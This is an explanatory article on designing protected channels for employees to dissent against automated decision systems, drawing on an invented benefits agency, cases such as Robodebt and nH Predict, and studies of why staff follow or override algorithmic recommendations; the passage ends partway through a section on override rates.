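# Designing institutional channels for protected dissent against automated decision systems

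## What a dissent channel against an automated decision system is

A dissent channel is a formal route for people inside an organisation to say that one of its decisions or policies is wrong. It has a named recipient, rules for answering and protection for the person who uses it. The US State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have run such channels for decades, and *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), compares theirs with those of four other federal agencies. A newer use is dissent against an automated decision system, meaning software that makes a decision about a person or case, or recommends one to an employee. Governments and companies use such systems to award benefits, set hours of home care, grant credit and screen job applicants. The systems may rely on machine learning or on a handful of fixed rules. *Human Oversight of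 Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), covers both kinds.

A hypothetical benefits agency has 50 caseworkers and an automated system that recommends a decision in each of 100,000 cases a year. A caseworker can accept or reject each recommendation. Each caseworker handles 2,000 a year, or about nine per working day. The system is right 95% of the time, so 5,000 recommendations a year are wrong, and each caseworker sees roughly two wrong ones among the 45 they handle each week.

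### One wrong refusal

A hotel cleaner applies to the invented agency for housing support. In March her employer paid her four months of overdue wages. The system treats the March figure as her normal monthly income and recommends a refusal. Her caseworker sees the line marked "arrears" on the payslip and presses the override button, and the cleaner gets her support. An override is an employee's decision to depart from a recommendation in one case.

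Suppose that 400 of the year's 5,000 errors have this cause. Each caseworker will see about eight of them, separated by about 250 other recommendations, so the mistake looks like a one-off to anyone who catches it. If the staff catch half, 200 people are still wrongly refused. The agency's refusals from last year also stand. Nobody has told the people who maintain the software, so it will make the same mistake next month.

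The caseworker may also be mistaken. Perhaps the agency's rules do count arrears as income. In that case, one caseworker overrides the system, a colleague accepts its decision, and the cleaner's rent depends on who handles her file. An override button doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding which of them has read the rules correctly.

Something close to this happened at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate, and from August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. A fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the real values, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions up to December 2017. Among calls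 with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. Staff also followed the tool less often when its score was too high. The tool flagged the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

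The overrides worked, at least partly, but the fault remained. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected it if the screen had shown the inputs behind the score, which implies that they did not. The paper does not say who eventually found it. We can only guess whether a dissent channel would have exposed the zeros sooner, but staff could open the correct records and were clearly noticing problems in individual calls. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), drawing on Vaughan's sociological work on the "normalization of deviance", describes how an organisation can come to treat warning signs as acceptable noise if dissent has no formal pathway and staff keep handling anomalies themselves without reporting them upward.

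### Dissent about a case and dissent about the system

Dissent here means a stated and recorded disagreement with a recommendation or with the system that produces it. Case-level dissent is disagreement with one recommendation: "this refusal is wrong, because the March pay includes arrears." An override becomes case-level dissent once the caseworker records the reason for it. System-level dissent is disagreement with how the system works, what it is for or whether the organisation should use it at all: "the system treats arrears as monthly income and will refuse everyone in this position." *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, found that where software handed out or directed the work, workers questioned both single assignments and recurring patterns in how the system organised their work.

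The best-documented example of system-level dissent concerns Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which could create false debts. For example, someone might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lose the job and draw benefits in the second half. Averaging would spread the wages over all 26 fortnights, at 1,000 dollars each. The 13 fortnights without work would then appear to contain undeclared income, and the calculation would show a debt for benefits the person was entitled to. In 2014, before the scheme began, an official had pointed out that Australian law assessed income fortnight by fortnight.

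In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and the compliance help desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). A year later she emailed the head of the department. She and other public servants told the royal commission that their concerns had not been taken seriously, The Canberra Times reported. The robodebt scheme continued until November 2019, according to the dates in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*.

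### Appeals, whistleblowing and feedback

Three other routes resemble dissent, and an organisation that has them may think it also has a dissent channel. The examples below come from the invented agency.

| Route | Who starts it | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent | An employee | A caseworker objects that the system counts arrears as monthly income | An answer under the channel's rules |
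| Appeal | The affected person | The cleaner contests her own refusal | A new decision in her case |
| Whistleblowing about law-breaking | Someone who knows of the breach | A clerk reports that a manager deleted payslips to speed up refusals | An investigation of the breach |
| Ordinary feedback | Any user of the software | A caseworker asks for larger type on the refusal screen | Nothing in particular |

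A single appeal can uncover an error that affects many people, and appeals can bring down a whole system. They rest on what Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* calls contestability, a person's right to know why the government is making a decision and to have a chance to challenge it. But the affected person sees only one decision, usually after it has done its damage, and often cannot tell what produced it. In 2011 Idaho introduced a tool that calculated care budgets for disabled people. Residents began telephoning a civil-liberties lawyer because the state had cut their benefits and they had no idea why. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes the class action that followed, on behalf of more than 4,000 people, and a judge's finding in 2016 that the state had built the tool on a small and unrepresentative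 set of data. Idaho also had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. An employee who handles such cases every day can see a pattern that no single claimant can, and can see it years before a court does.

Whistleblowing is harder to separate from dissent. In the US government, inspectors general look for waste, fraud, abuse and breaches of law, and POGO quotes the chairman of their council as saying that they do not settle policy disputes. A caseworker who thinks a lawful system is a bad one therefore has nothing to report to them, and whistleblower statutes do not always protect such disagreement. Taylor's messages included both kinds of complaint. She objected to a method of calculation and, in the same correspondence, called the result a fraudulent act. Officials had warned in January 2015 that the plan would need new legislation, but the solicitor-general did not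 advise until September 2019 that averaged tax data could not by itself prove an overpayment. Someone in Taylor's place cannot know in advance whether she is reporting a poor method or an illegal one. A channel that requires her to decide which it is before she can submit a report will miss some of the most important messages.

Feedback is weak because nobody has to do anything with it. A help desk ordinarily explains to staff how to apply a procedure, so it is a poor place to argue that the procedure is wrong. Taylor had to make that argument to a help desk, among other places.

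### One system in place of fifty judgements

Officials make mistakes without software too, but automated systems need their own dissent channel more because of how their errors are distributed than because of how many they make.

Before the invented agency bought the system, its 50 caseworkers each decided cases alone. Suppose that they also got 5,000 cases a year wrong, and that five of them misunderstood the rule on arrears. Those five would have refused about 40 of the 400 applicants in the cleaner's position, and their 45 colleagues would have paid the other 360. A supervisor or a welfare adviser is likely to notice two files with the same facts and opposite outcomes. The system gets all 400 wrong in the same way, so comparing those files would not reveal the error.

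The same effect appears when a person applies twice. If caseworkers make independent errors in 5% of decisions, an eligible person has a one in 400 chance (0.05 × 0.05) of getting a wrong decision both times. An automated system with the same error rate that treats identical facts identically repeats its first mistake, so the chance is one in 20. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of this effect, which is the observed rate at which people fail with every decision-maker divided by the rate that chance alone would produce. Independent caseworkers would score 1, and the system, before any override, scores 20.

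Real caseworkers would fall somewhere in between, because they attend the same training and share some of the same prejudices. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that human recruiters also share biases, though unevenly. In one hiring study they cite, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Their own experiments moderately support the argument. Models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often, but results were mixed for models adapted from one shared general-purpose model.

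*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) uses "retail bias" for the bias of one official, which affects only that official's cases, and "wholesale bias" for the bias of a system, which affects every case it handles. Michigan's automated search for unemployment fraud made roughly 48,000 accusations, and a state review cited by Brown and colleagues found that 93% of the fraud determinations were wrong. In Arkansas, nurses used their discretion in awarding hours of home care to disabled people until 2016, when the state took that discretion away and relied on an algorithm, Arkansas Online reported. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 paid hours of care a week to 32, though his condition had not changed. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who sued the state and is therefore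 not a neutral source. The state may have wanted some of those cuts. *Calculated Need*, by the advocacy group Upturn, describes such algorithms as political and budgetary tools. If that is right, a nurse who objects to the cuts is objecting to the system's purpose, and correcting the formula would not resolve the objection.

The academic case against relying on a single algorithm is weaker than it looks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. The result applies to decision-makers whose choices affect one another, such as firms competing for the same recruits, and a benefits agency has no such rivals. Raghavan has since taken a milder view. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture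 and its Critics*, argue that a shared hiring algorithm need not shut more people out, because the number of jobs stays the same and a job denied to one candidate goes to another. They accept, however, that pooling independent judgements has informational value.

Their argument about jobs does not carry over to benefits. Refusing the cleaner frees no place for anyone else, because her eligibility does not depend on other applicants. Their point that faults may be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm does carry over, and it favours the single system. Correcting that system saves 400 applicants a year, compared with eight for correcting one confused caseworker. This is the best argument for a dissent channel, since someone still has to report the fault to a person who can correct it. Buying a second model to check the first is a doubtful substitute for the channel.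 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, often agree even when they are wrong.

### Four questions for any design

Any such channel has to survive in an organisation that probably bought the system to save time and money. Under efficiency-optimising logic, managers judge everything, including dissent, by speed, cost and adherence to recommendations. By those measures, the cleaner's override counts as twenty lost minutes and a mark against the caseworker. The EDPS describes Robodebt in these terms, with performance targets that prioritised the volume of debt notices over their accuracy.

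A designer has to decide who may dissent, about what, to whom and with what effect. POGO found that federal agencies make these decisions very differently.

Caseworkers have an obvious claim to use a dissent channel because, as Adensamer and colleagues observe, staff usually have no say in whether their employer adopts a system but remain responsible for the decisions they take with it. Other workers also have relevant knowledge. A telephone clerk at the invented agency hears from refused applicants all day, and an engineer at the supplier may have known about the arrears problem before any caseworker did. Only some of the federal channels are open to contractors' employees.

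A dissent channel can cover a narrow or wide range of subjects. A form whose first required field is a case number invites dissent about individual cases and leaves no room to report that the system does the same thing to everyone. Some agencies accept dissent on almost any policy, while others accept it only on listed issues. For an automated system, the list would have to include the system's purpose, or the Arkansas nurse could not raise her objection through the channel.

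Whether dissent can change anything depends on who receives it. A caseworker's supervisor can approve an override but cannot alter the software, while the supplier, which can alter it, has no authority to rule on whether arrears count as income. Taylor tried a supervisor, a help desk and finally the head of the department, and it is not obvious from the outside which of them should have been responsible for the problem.

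Channels differ most in their effect. A reporting mechanism makes leaders aware of a dissent without requiring them to resolve it. A resolution mechanism requires an investigation and a reasoned conclusion, which takes longer and, in POGO's assessment, is much more likely to produce an identifiable change. Either kind can include a hold, which suspends a decision or the whole system while someone examines the dissent. Without a hold, errors continue during the wait. The invented agency's system makes 400 arrears errors a year, so a three-month wait allows another 100 wrong recommendations. If caseworkers catch half of those, 50 more people are wrongly refused.

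## Why staff follow recommendations they think are wrong

A dissent channel is useless until somebody raises a dissent, even if it can suspend the whole system. The caseworker who spots the word "arrears" on the cleaner's payslip can override the refusal, or accept it and open the next file. Accepting takes a few seconds, and probably nobody will ever ask her about it. If most of her colleagues do the same, the channel's inbox stays empty, and a manager could easily take that as proof the system works.

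Some staff accept wrong recommendations because they believe them. They have no dissent to voice, but better training or a clearer screen may help them. Others have doubts but keep them to themselves, and the designer's first task is to find out why. The most likely causes are too little time for each case, targets for following the system, blame for people who deviate from it, and the protection from blame that people get by following it.

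### When dissent is worth the trouble

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. It shows how these pressures combine and does not estimate how any real employee behaves.

Let p be the caseworker's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Dissenting takes time and effort, c. If she dissents and is right, she earns credit b but may also face a penalty Lr, such as a supervisor's irritation. If she dissents and is wrong, she faces a penalty Lw. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she may face blame from her managers, k. Following a correct one carries no penalty.

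On average, then, dissent brings her p(b − Lr) − (1 − p)Lw − c, and silence brings her −pk. Dissent is the better choice when

p(b + k − Lr) > c + (1 − p)Lw

which is the same as

p > (c + Lw) / (b + k + Lw − Lr)

Let b = 1, so that the credit for one correct dissent is the unit of measurement, and let k = 1, Lr = 0, c = 0.5 and Lw = 2. The threshold is then 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. A caseworker who thinks there is a 60% chance that the cleaner's refusal is wrong is below the threshold, so she will let the refusal stand. She does this even if she is diligent and has no special faith in computers, because the penalty for being wrong in public is twice the credit for being right.

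This calculation does not include the cleaner's rent. Many caseworkers would care about it, which makes b larger, and Colleen Taylor, who kept writing to her superiors about Robodebt, evidently did. But a channel that works only for people as stubborn as Taylor will miss most of what staff know.

### Time

A caseworker at the invented agency handles nine files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives her about 50 minutes for each. The override on the cleaner's file took 20 minutes. She would have time for two like it each week if she knew which two of her 45 weekly recommendations were wrong. If comparing the system's inputs with the applicant's documents takes five minutes per file, checking every file takes three and three-quarter hours a week, half a working day, and turns up two errors at most. The c in the rule covers the dissent itself but not the search for errors.

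Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out what effort alone does to a perfectly rational person. In their model she sees a recommendation that has a known probability P_AI of being right. She can accept it, or she can work out her own answer, which will be right with probability P_H but costs effort λ. A correct decision earns her γ and a wrong one costs her β. She accepts whenever

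P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If γ and β are both 1 and the effort lowers her payoff by 0.2, she accepts unless her own judgement is more than ten percentage points more accurate than the system's. She can therefore have good reason to click "accept" even when she knows she would do better. Training won't change this unless it also makes the work quicker.

A further experiment tested whether pay could close this gap. In it, 180 people recruited online sorted up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories, with an AI's answer and confidence level shown beside each photograph. They had five minutes for the whole set, so time spent on one photograph left less for the others. A third of them earned 6 pence per correct answer, however they reached it. Another third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to work out the answer themselves. The rest earned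 3 pence per correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence if they had worked out the answer themselves when the AI had low confidence.

| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy | Pictures completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses affected how often people tried for themselves far more than how often they were right. Under the flat bonus, participants often chose to "solve" a picture and then entered the AI's answer, at a rate of 45% compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of them explained that they did this to collect the extra pay. The targeted bonus was more effective than the flat one on pictures that people usually judge better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%.

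The participants were strangers who were paid very little and had no supervisor or career to protect, so the experiment isolates effort and leaves out everything else that might keep a caseworker quiet. Its result is still a good reason not to pay staff a fixed sum per override. In a benefits agency, a bonus offered only when the system is uncertain could miss serious errors. A system that mistakes arrears for monthly income may rate the refusal as certain, in which case no bonus would be offered on the cleaner's file.

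Screen layout can also make disagreeing take more effort at work. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied room prices at nine hotels whose managers received recommendations from an outside firm's software. Managers could accept a set of recommended prices with one click, but to set a different price they had to open other screens and type it in. When they changed a price, they chose the recommended one 84% of the time, and 95% of the time when the recommendation differed from the current price by more than 10%.

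Hotel managers tend to examine large recommended price changes less carefully than small ones. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to differences in which managers respond. Only managers with time to spare respond to a small recommended change, and some of them work out a price of their own. Managers with no time to spare also respond to a large one, but they accept the recommendation as it is. The study's estimates suggest that managers could obtain very precise information about the right price but rarely used it.

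Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software exaggerated the necessary price changes by about 20%, apparently because busy managers were more likely to respond to a more dramatic recommendation. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a short summary of the study, suggests that this could happen wherever a human can fall back on a default, including in medicine and the courts. That is conjecture, but a buyer might ask whether its supplier benefits when staff accept more recommendations.

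The hotel estimates support letting the algorithm set prices without managers, but that lesson may not carry over to a benefits agency. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement cut expected losses from mispricing by only 1% to 2%, while handing all pricing to the algorithm would cut them by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain comes from changing prices more often, and a benefits agency decides each claim once. Hotels also lose money on their own bad prices, whereas the cleaner, rather than the agency, bears the cost of a bad refusal.

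### Adherence targets

Managers use adherence targets to specify how closely staff must follow recommendations. The best-known example concerns naviHealth, a care-management company that the American health insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Its tool, nH Predict, projects how many days a patient will need in rehabilitation. The patients are members of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover to older Americans.

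InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news outlet STAT that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, an employee who added one day because she thought a patient needed it would miss the goal. If they applied it to her average, she would have to offset that day by shortening another patient's stay.

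The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, who called the tool a guide and denied that it makes coverage decisions. The spokesperson said those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Both accounts could be true, since employees might formally decide each case on Medicare's criteria while their managers graded them on how far they departed from the tool's projection.

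Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the insurer used the nH Predict tool instead of the claims review it had promised, and that the tool overrode physicians' judgement. In February 2025 the judge allowed part of the suit to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that two claims survived.

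On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents. The judge granted six of the seven requested categories in whole or in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360 reported that these include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement. The order does not establish what the records contain.

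The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota later gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to file expert declarations in support of a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group filed its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) in August. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the company was introducing a new defence only weeks before expert reports were due. The motions to certify a class were still to come. The 1% goal therefore still rests on a journalist's account of internal documents, and the harm to patients is still an allegation.

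Suppose that management at the invented agency tells staff to follow the system 98% of the time. A caseworker may then override only 40 of her 2,000 recommendations a year. Even if every override is correct, 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations still go out under her name, or 3,000 across the agency. The detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that staff challenge, therefore cannot exceed 40%, however good the staff are.

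A target of 95% matches the system's accuracy and looks more reasonable, but it gives each caseworker exactly 100 overrides for 100 errors, so one mistaken override leaves her unable to correct every error. The target also counts correct and foolish overrides the same way. A caseworker who has used 38 of her 40 overrides by October has a reason to save the last two, so if the cleaner applies in November, she may follow the system's recommendation even if she thinks it is wrong.

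### Blame for the person who deviates

Managers can discourage dissent without any formal target. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers received an AI's recommendation and either followed it or used their own judgement. Other participants, acting as managers, then set the decision-makers' bonuses. The managers gave smaller bonuses to people who had departed from the recommendation, even when the departure was justified and led to a better result.

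This account comes from a press release distributed by ResponseSource, which omits the number of participants and the size of the cuts. According to the release, managers in different versions of the experiment saw all of the recommendations, one or none, but it does not break down the results by version. The release is therefore evidence that such a penalty can exist, but not of how large it is. A manager might reasonably suspect that a good result against the software's advice was luck, but the employee still loses the money. A pay cut for dissenting is retaliation, which means any adverse treatment of a person because they dissented, whether or not the manager sees it as punishment.

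In the decision rule, that penalty is Lr. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse something closer to Lw, an extra loss for people who go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. One of their examples is a judge who can release a defendant or hold him in jail. Jailing someone who would have behaved costs c_I, and releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear costs c_II. Without a recommendation, the judge should release when the chance of a bad outcome is no more than

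c_I / (c_I + c_II)

Now an algorithm recommends jail. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and it goes badly, she suffers an additional loss, Δ, perhaps from an audit or a newspaper. Her threshold falls to

c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ)

With all three costs equal to 1, the threshold drops from one half to one third. A judge who puts the defendant's risk at 40%, after allowing for whatever the algorithm knows, would have released him before but now jails him, because acting on the same opinion now carries a higher penalty.

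The cleaner's caseworker may be in the same position. Paying a claim that later proves invalid would embarrass her, so refusal is the safe choice. She might refuse the cleaner's claim even if she thinks it 60% likely that the cleaner qualifies.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the extra loss may come from the institution, if deviating from a recommendation triggers an audit. It may also come from ordinary loss aversion, if people treat the recommendation as a baseline and feel losses against it more keenly than gains. An agency can change whom it audits much more easily than how people feel about losses. For either source, the paper proposes letting the algorithm withhold its recommendation in borderline cases. That discards some information, but it frees people to use their own. The argument is theoretical, and withholding would not help with errors like the arrears refusal, which the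 system does not treat as borderline.

Judges seem to follow algorithmic recommendations more often when they face public scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and there was little change in how often defendants misbehaved before trial.

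### Cover for the person who follows

An employee who follows a recommendation can also point to it afterwards to defend the decision. The best field evidence for this comes from Kentucky, where judges could already see a prediction of whether each defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against setting money bail (the sum a defendant must post to leave jail) when the predicted risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

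Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 50% after a policy introduced algorithmic recommendations. Some of that increase may have come from the policy's requirement that judges consider the algorithm's predictions. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself, in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

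Albright's explanation is that following a recommendation reduces a judge's share of the blame for a mistake. If she releases someone on her own initiative and he commits a crime, she is blamed alone, whereas if the policy recommended release, some of the blame goes to whoever wrote it. Albright infers this motive from the pattern of decisions rather than from direct evidence of what judges were thinking, but a theory in which recommendations only supply information would have predicted no change in those decisions.

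In Kentucky, the cover that decision-makers got from following recommendations helped defendants. At the invented agency, it would support whatever the system recommends, including the refusal in the cleaner's case. This cover also needs a different remedy from the blame that dissenters face. An agency could stop punishing dissenters and still find that nobody dissents, because following the system remains perfectly safe.

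The illustrative rule makes it possible to compare the causes. In every row below, the credit for a correct dissent is 1.

| Invented situation | k | Lr | c | Lw | Dissent when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.625 |
| Dissenting takes less time | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.525 |
| Managers penalise even correct dissent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Following gives full cover | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.83 |
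| Full cover, and a penalty for correct dissent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 (never) |
| Full cover, but dissent is quick and mistakes cost little | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

In the fifth row, even a caseworker who knows the refusal is wrong does no better by objecting than by staying silent, because she gains 1 in credit but loses 0.5 in time and 0.5 in penalties.

On these numbers, a faster form alone lowers the threshold by only a tenth, because fear of being wrong is still the main deterrent. Combining it with a much smaller penalty for honest mistakes, as in the last row, lowers the threshold to 0.28 with k still at zero, which means the agency doesn't have to blame anyone for following the system.

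Raising k could easily backfire, though it is the obvious quick fix. Suppose the agency starts disciplining caseworkers who accept wrong recommendations. A caseworker who notices the arrears problem in June has probably accepted several such refusals since January. Reporting the fault would expose her own record, so the threat of discipline that pushes her to challenge the next refusal may also stop her from telling anyone about the pattern.

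At a threshold of 0.28, challenges from caseworkers who are only just suspicious enough to speak will be mistaken about seven times in ten. An agency that wants to hear early warnings therefore has to accept many mistaken challenges without making caseworkers regret raising them.

Personnel files don't record k or Lw, but a designer can look for proxies. She can time a dissent from start to finish, including the search for documents, and check whether the appraisal form mentions following recommendations. She can also find out whether auditors examine only overrides or also a sample of acceptances, and ask staff what happened to the last colleague who dissented and turned out to be right.

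### Choosing not to know

The caseworker discussed so far already suspects an error, but pay can also discourage people from looking for the facts that would raise that suspicion. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, gives the number of participants as 2,512 and describes the set-up. Each pair of applicants consisted of two unemployed people, one with less than a 10% chance of default according to an AI and the other with more than 90%. Participants could fund the applicant the AI favoured or override it and approve both. Before deciding, they could ask to see the factors behind the rating. A randomly chosen group of participants earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid.

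In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version of the study that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanation about ten percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants who learned that the AI had marked down non-White or female applicants were more likely to override it, and an override could cost them money.

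The finding is limited in scope, because the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished when Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with arbitrary details. People were avoiding an uncomfortable fact about discrimination, and perhaps about themselves. They may not avoid an accounting error over arrears in the same way, although a caseworker who is appraised on how many files she closes has her own reason not to look for one.

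Chan's second experiment fits the cleaner's case better because it removed the moral conflict. Participants saw a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They were then told privately that the applicant had spent those two years earning a full-time professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, since they would know the label was unreliable if it was based on the gap. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only after someone explained the reasoning to them.

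A caseworker who can see that the March pay includes arrears has the same kind of private fact. She also needs to know that the system refused the claim because of the March figure but, on Chan's evidence, she may not realise that this is worth asking about.

### The pressure to override

Staff also face pressure to disagree with the software, because an employee who always agrees with it may seem unnecessary. Weitzner (2024) models this worry in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*. In the model, only the worker knows whether he is more or less accurate than the algorithm. His manager sees both forecasts and, later, the outcome. The firm would do best if workers who are more accurate than the algorithm used their own judgement and the others copied it.

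An arrangement in which only strong workers override the algorithm cannot last, because an override would then prove that a worker was strong, and every weak worker would start overriding too. Weitzner derives an outcome in which weak workers sometimes override the algorithm even though they know it is probably right.

In a hypothetical workplace with equal numbers of strong and weak workers, the algorithm is right 80% of the time, strong workers 90% and weak workers 60%. If the weak workers always copied the algorithm, average accuracy would be 85%. If they overrode it every time they disagreed, the average would fall to 75%, below the algorithm's own 80%. Weitzner also finds that the problem grows as the algorithm becomes less reliable, since overriding it then has less of a downside and strong workers do it more often.

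The model depends on the manager eventually learning who was right. A refused applicant who gives up leaves no record of whether the refusal was correct, so a caseworker has less chance of building a reputation this way than a financial forecaster has. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This is consistent with the model, but plain misjudgement could also explain it.

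Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the effect of reputation directly. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help choose the 30% of workers whom the firm would invite back at double pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

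Workers switched to the AI less often when switching was visible, in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had no good reason to hold back, because Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their strong track records did not help either. They seemed to fear looking unsure of their own judgement. This fear had some basis, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

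Kremer and his colleagues found that managers punished people for overriding the AI, while Almog found that people expected and imposed punishment for deferring to it. The order of events may explain the difference. Almog's workers made their own judgments before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the evaluator could see how often they backed down. In Kremer's experiment the recommendation came first, so managers could see when people rejected it. The invented agency resembles Kremer's experiment, and its caseworkers are not competing for a new contract, so the pressure to follow the AI is probably stronger there. This is a guess, and it could be wrong in an office where people expect the software to replace them.

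Needless overrides would hurt the dissent channel as well as the applicants. If the agency's caseworkers challenged 2% of the 95,000 correct recommendations to look independent, they would produce 1,900 baseless disputes a year, which would take more than 600 hours at 20 minutes each. Someone would also have to find the arrears complaints among them. An agency that publishes each caseworker's override rate is likely to strengthen whichever pressure its staff already feel. Publishing the rates by type of case instead would show that staff override refusals involving arrears unusually often, without revealing to managers which of the 50 caseworkers disagrees most.

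## Designing the override of a single recommendation

When the caseworker pressed the override button on the cleaner's file, her decision took effect at once. Nobody checked it or asked her why. The agency could instead make her write a justification, find a supervisor or wait for a colleague to look at the file. Each choice affects how many wrong recommendations staff fix and how many correct ones they override by mistake.

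### How often staff override

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change a person's profile but rarely did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, written before the scheme ended in December 2019, cites early statistics showing that they changed it in just under 1% of cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share below 4%, though the two figures may cover different periods.

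Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will be assaulted again. VioGén has run since 2007 and handled at least six million cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish inmates not to be automatically monitored in fear of AI Act*. The EDPS cites a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, which found that officers followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time.

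Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and about 100 "validators" decide whether to accept its result. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that in about 2021 an official estimated that they agreed with it "in 95% of cases, if not more". He also confirmed that nobody outside the administration had audited the tool. The 95% figure may no longer apply, because the Catalan government planned to update RisCanvi in 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025).

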